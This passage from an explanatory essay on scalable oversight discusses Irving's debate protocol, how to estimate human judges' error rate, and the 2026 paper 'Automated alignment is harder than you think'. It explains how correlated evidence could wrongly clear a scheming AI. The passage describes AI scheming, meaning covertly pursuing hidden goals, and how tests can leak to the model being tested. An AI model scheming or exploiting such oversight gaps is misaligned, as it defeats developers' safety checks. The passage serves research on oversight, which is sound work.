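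Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, objected that no experiment could verify ε, because many of the questions have no ground truth to compare people's answers with. Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and that comparing these with the ordinary ones gives some idea of ε, if μ is known. Alternatively, developers could choose ε by raising it until the system stopped making useful progress, then lowering it a little, though Irving conceded that this second option "isn't amazing".

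The first reply works for errors that come from haste or ignorance, but not for errors that the experts share with the ordinary judges, as when a whole department marks six points too low. The second reply doesn't measure human error at all. If the system stops being useful above 2% and people are wrong on 5% of the questions, the developer would settle on a limit just below 2% and get no warning that human error exceeds it. Dai's objection therefore still applies to the questions that matter most here, where even the best available experts may be wrong. The protocol still helps, because it replaces the assumption that judges are right with a weaker one that people can state precisely and test in part.

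### Evidence that shares an assumption

People could judge every piece of evidence correctly and still combine the pieces wrongly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to a plan for using AI agents to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents would help assess whether the next, more capable AI is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. If the assessment is favourable, that AI then helps assess its successor.

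The researchers assume that the agents are not scheming, but argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong. Much of the work consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, safe model reveals about a larger one.

Human researchers also make errors on such tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' errors to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval leaves the errors that people tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues similarly note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level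 problems yet fail in unintuitive ways.

Even if every paper were sound, combining their evidence would still be a problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that the AI is scheming, and each paper's results are twice as likely if it is not. If the papers were independent, they would multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, leaving about a 0.1% chance of scheming.

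Now suppose that, even after the ten results, there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are worthless and the odds are still even. The chance of scheming is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

which is about 50 times higher. More papers based on the same theory could never bring it below 5%. The formula for false agreement describes two checkers, and here there may be hundreds of papers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related.

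This is a particular problem for debate. Debate works best when a claim follows logically from its parts, so that one failed step is enough to decide the outcome. But an overall safety assessment combines many probabilities, and the result depends on how they are related. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing scalable oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine them. If the assessment is divided into smaller questions, some will still need difficult judgement, though dividing it can help if those questions are easier than the original.

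A year earlier, Buhl and colleagues suggested that several independent arguments might make a decent safety case even if each had flaws. Three of the 2026 paper's four authors also worked on the earlier paper. The positions are compatible, but the later paper explains why independent arguments may be hard to find.

Science usually corrects errors of judgement through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this would happen in time here, because an overly favourable assessment could put a dangerous AI into use before anyone found the mistake. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the same plan, gives a more hopeful view of experimental alignment research, because such research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. That record depends partly on being able to try again after a mistake.

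Readers raised other objections in the comments on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong. One reader expects people to know that AI-written research contains errors and to discount it, so millions of AI papers might count for as much as thousands of human ones. The main problem would then be slow progress rather than false confidence.

Discounting reduces the error in the example but doesn't remove it. Someone who counted the ten papers as five would estimate a 3% chance of scheming, which is still too low. If there were forty papers and they counted them as twenty, they would estimate about one in a million, while the true figure would still be at least 5%. Readers have to limit the total weight they give to all papers that share the theory, which requires noticing that the papers share it. Another comment describes an interface that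 would display shared assumptions and datasets next to each result, though its designer had not yet found a version worth using.

A commenter who works on testing physical AI systems, such as robots, argues that part of the problem is easier than the paper implies, because engineers can measure which situations a test has covered and whether the system behaved acceptably in them, instead of relying on one overall judgement. The commenter accepts that this doesn't help with correlated evidence. A fourth comment compares the problem to the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had used data from a period when house prices only rose to estimate how likely loans were to fail together, so their models seemed sound until prices fell.

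### What researchers need to know about human judges

These methods all depend on facts about people that mathematics can't supply. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, lists the questions it wants researchers to study. The experiments so far answer some of them in part:

| Question about people | Why it matters | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Are confident raters more often right? | Their ratings could count for more | Carro and colleagues found that highly confident judgements after a debate were more reliable |
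| Do groups judge better than individuals? | Developers could use panels | Weighted voting gave the best results for people in Carro's experiments |
| Does more time help? | Slower ratings mean less training data | In Recchia's second experiment, people became more confident in wrong answers after research |
| Can non-experts recognise a trustworthy expert by tone? | They could judge claims they don't understand | Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric helped right and wrong sides alike |
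| Do small changes to a question change the answer? | Some forms of debate fail if they do | AISI knew of no earlier work |

AISI also asks which questions people should put to a stronger model, and whether people ignore an AI assistant's advice or follow it too closely. It wants researchers to test new forms of debate with human debaters before AI systems are able to carry them out, as Barnes did when she discovered obfuscated arguments.

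To use Irving's protocol, researchers need to know people's error rate on the questions that debaters choose, not just their average accuracy. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying questions that are hard for non-experts but easy for experts, whose answers can stand in for ground truth. Researchers could train debaters to win before non-expert judges, collect the questions the debaters ask, and have experts answer the same questions. If non-experts were wrong on 2% of ordinary questions and 15% of the debaters' questions, a limit on the error rate based on ordinary questions would be far too low. Repeating the measurement during training would show whether the error rate was still rising.
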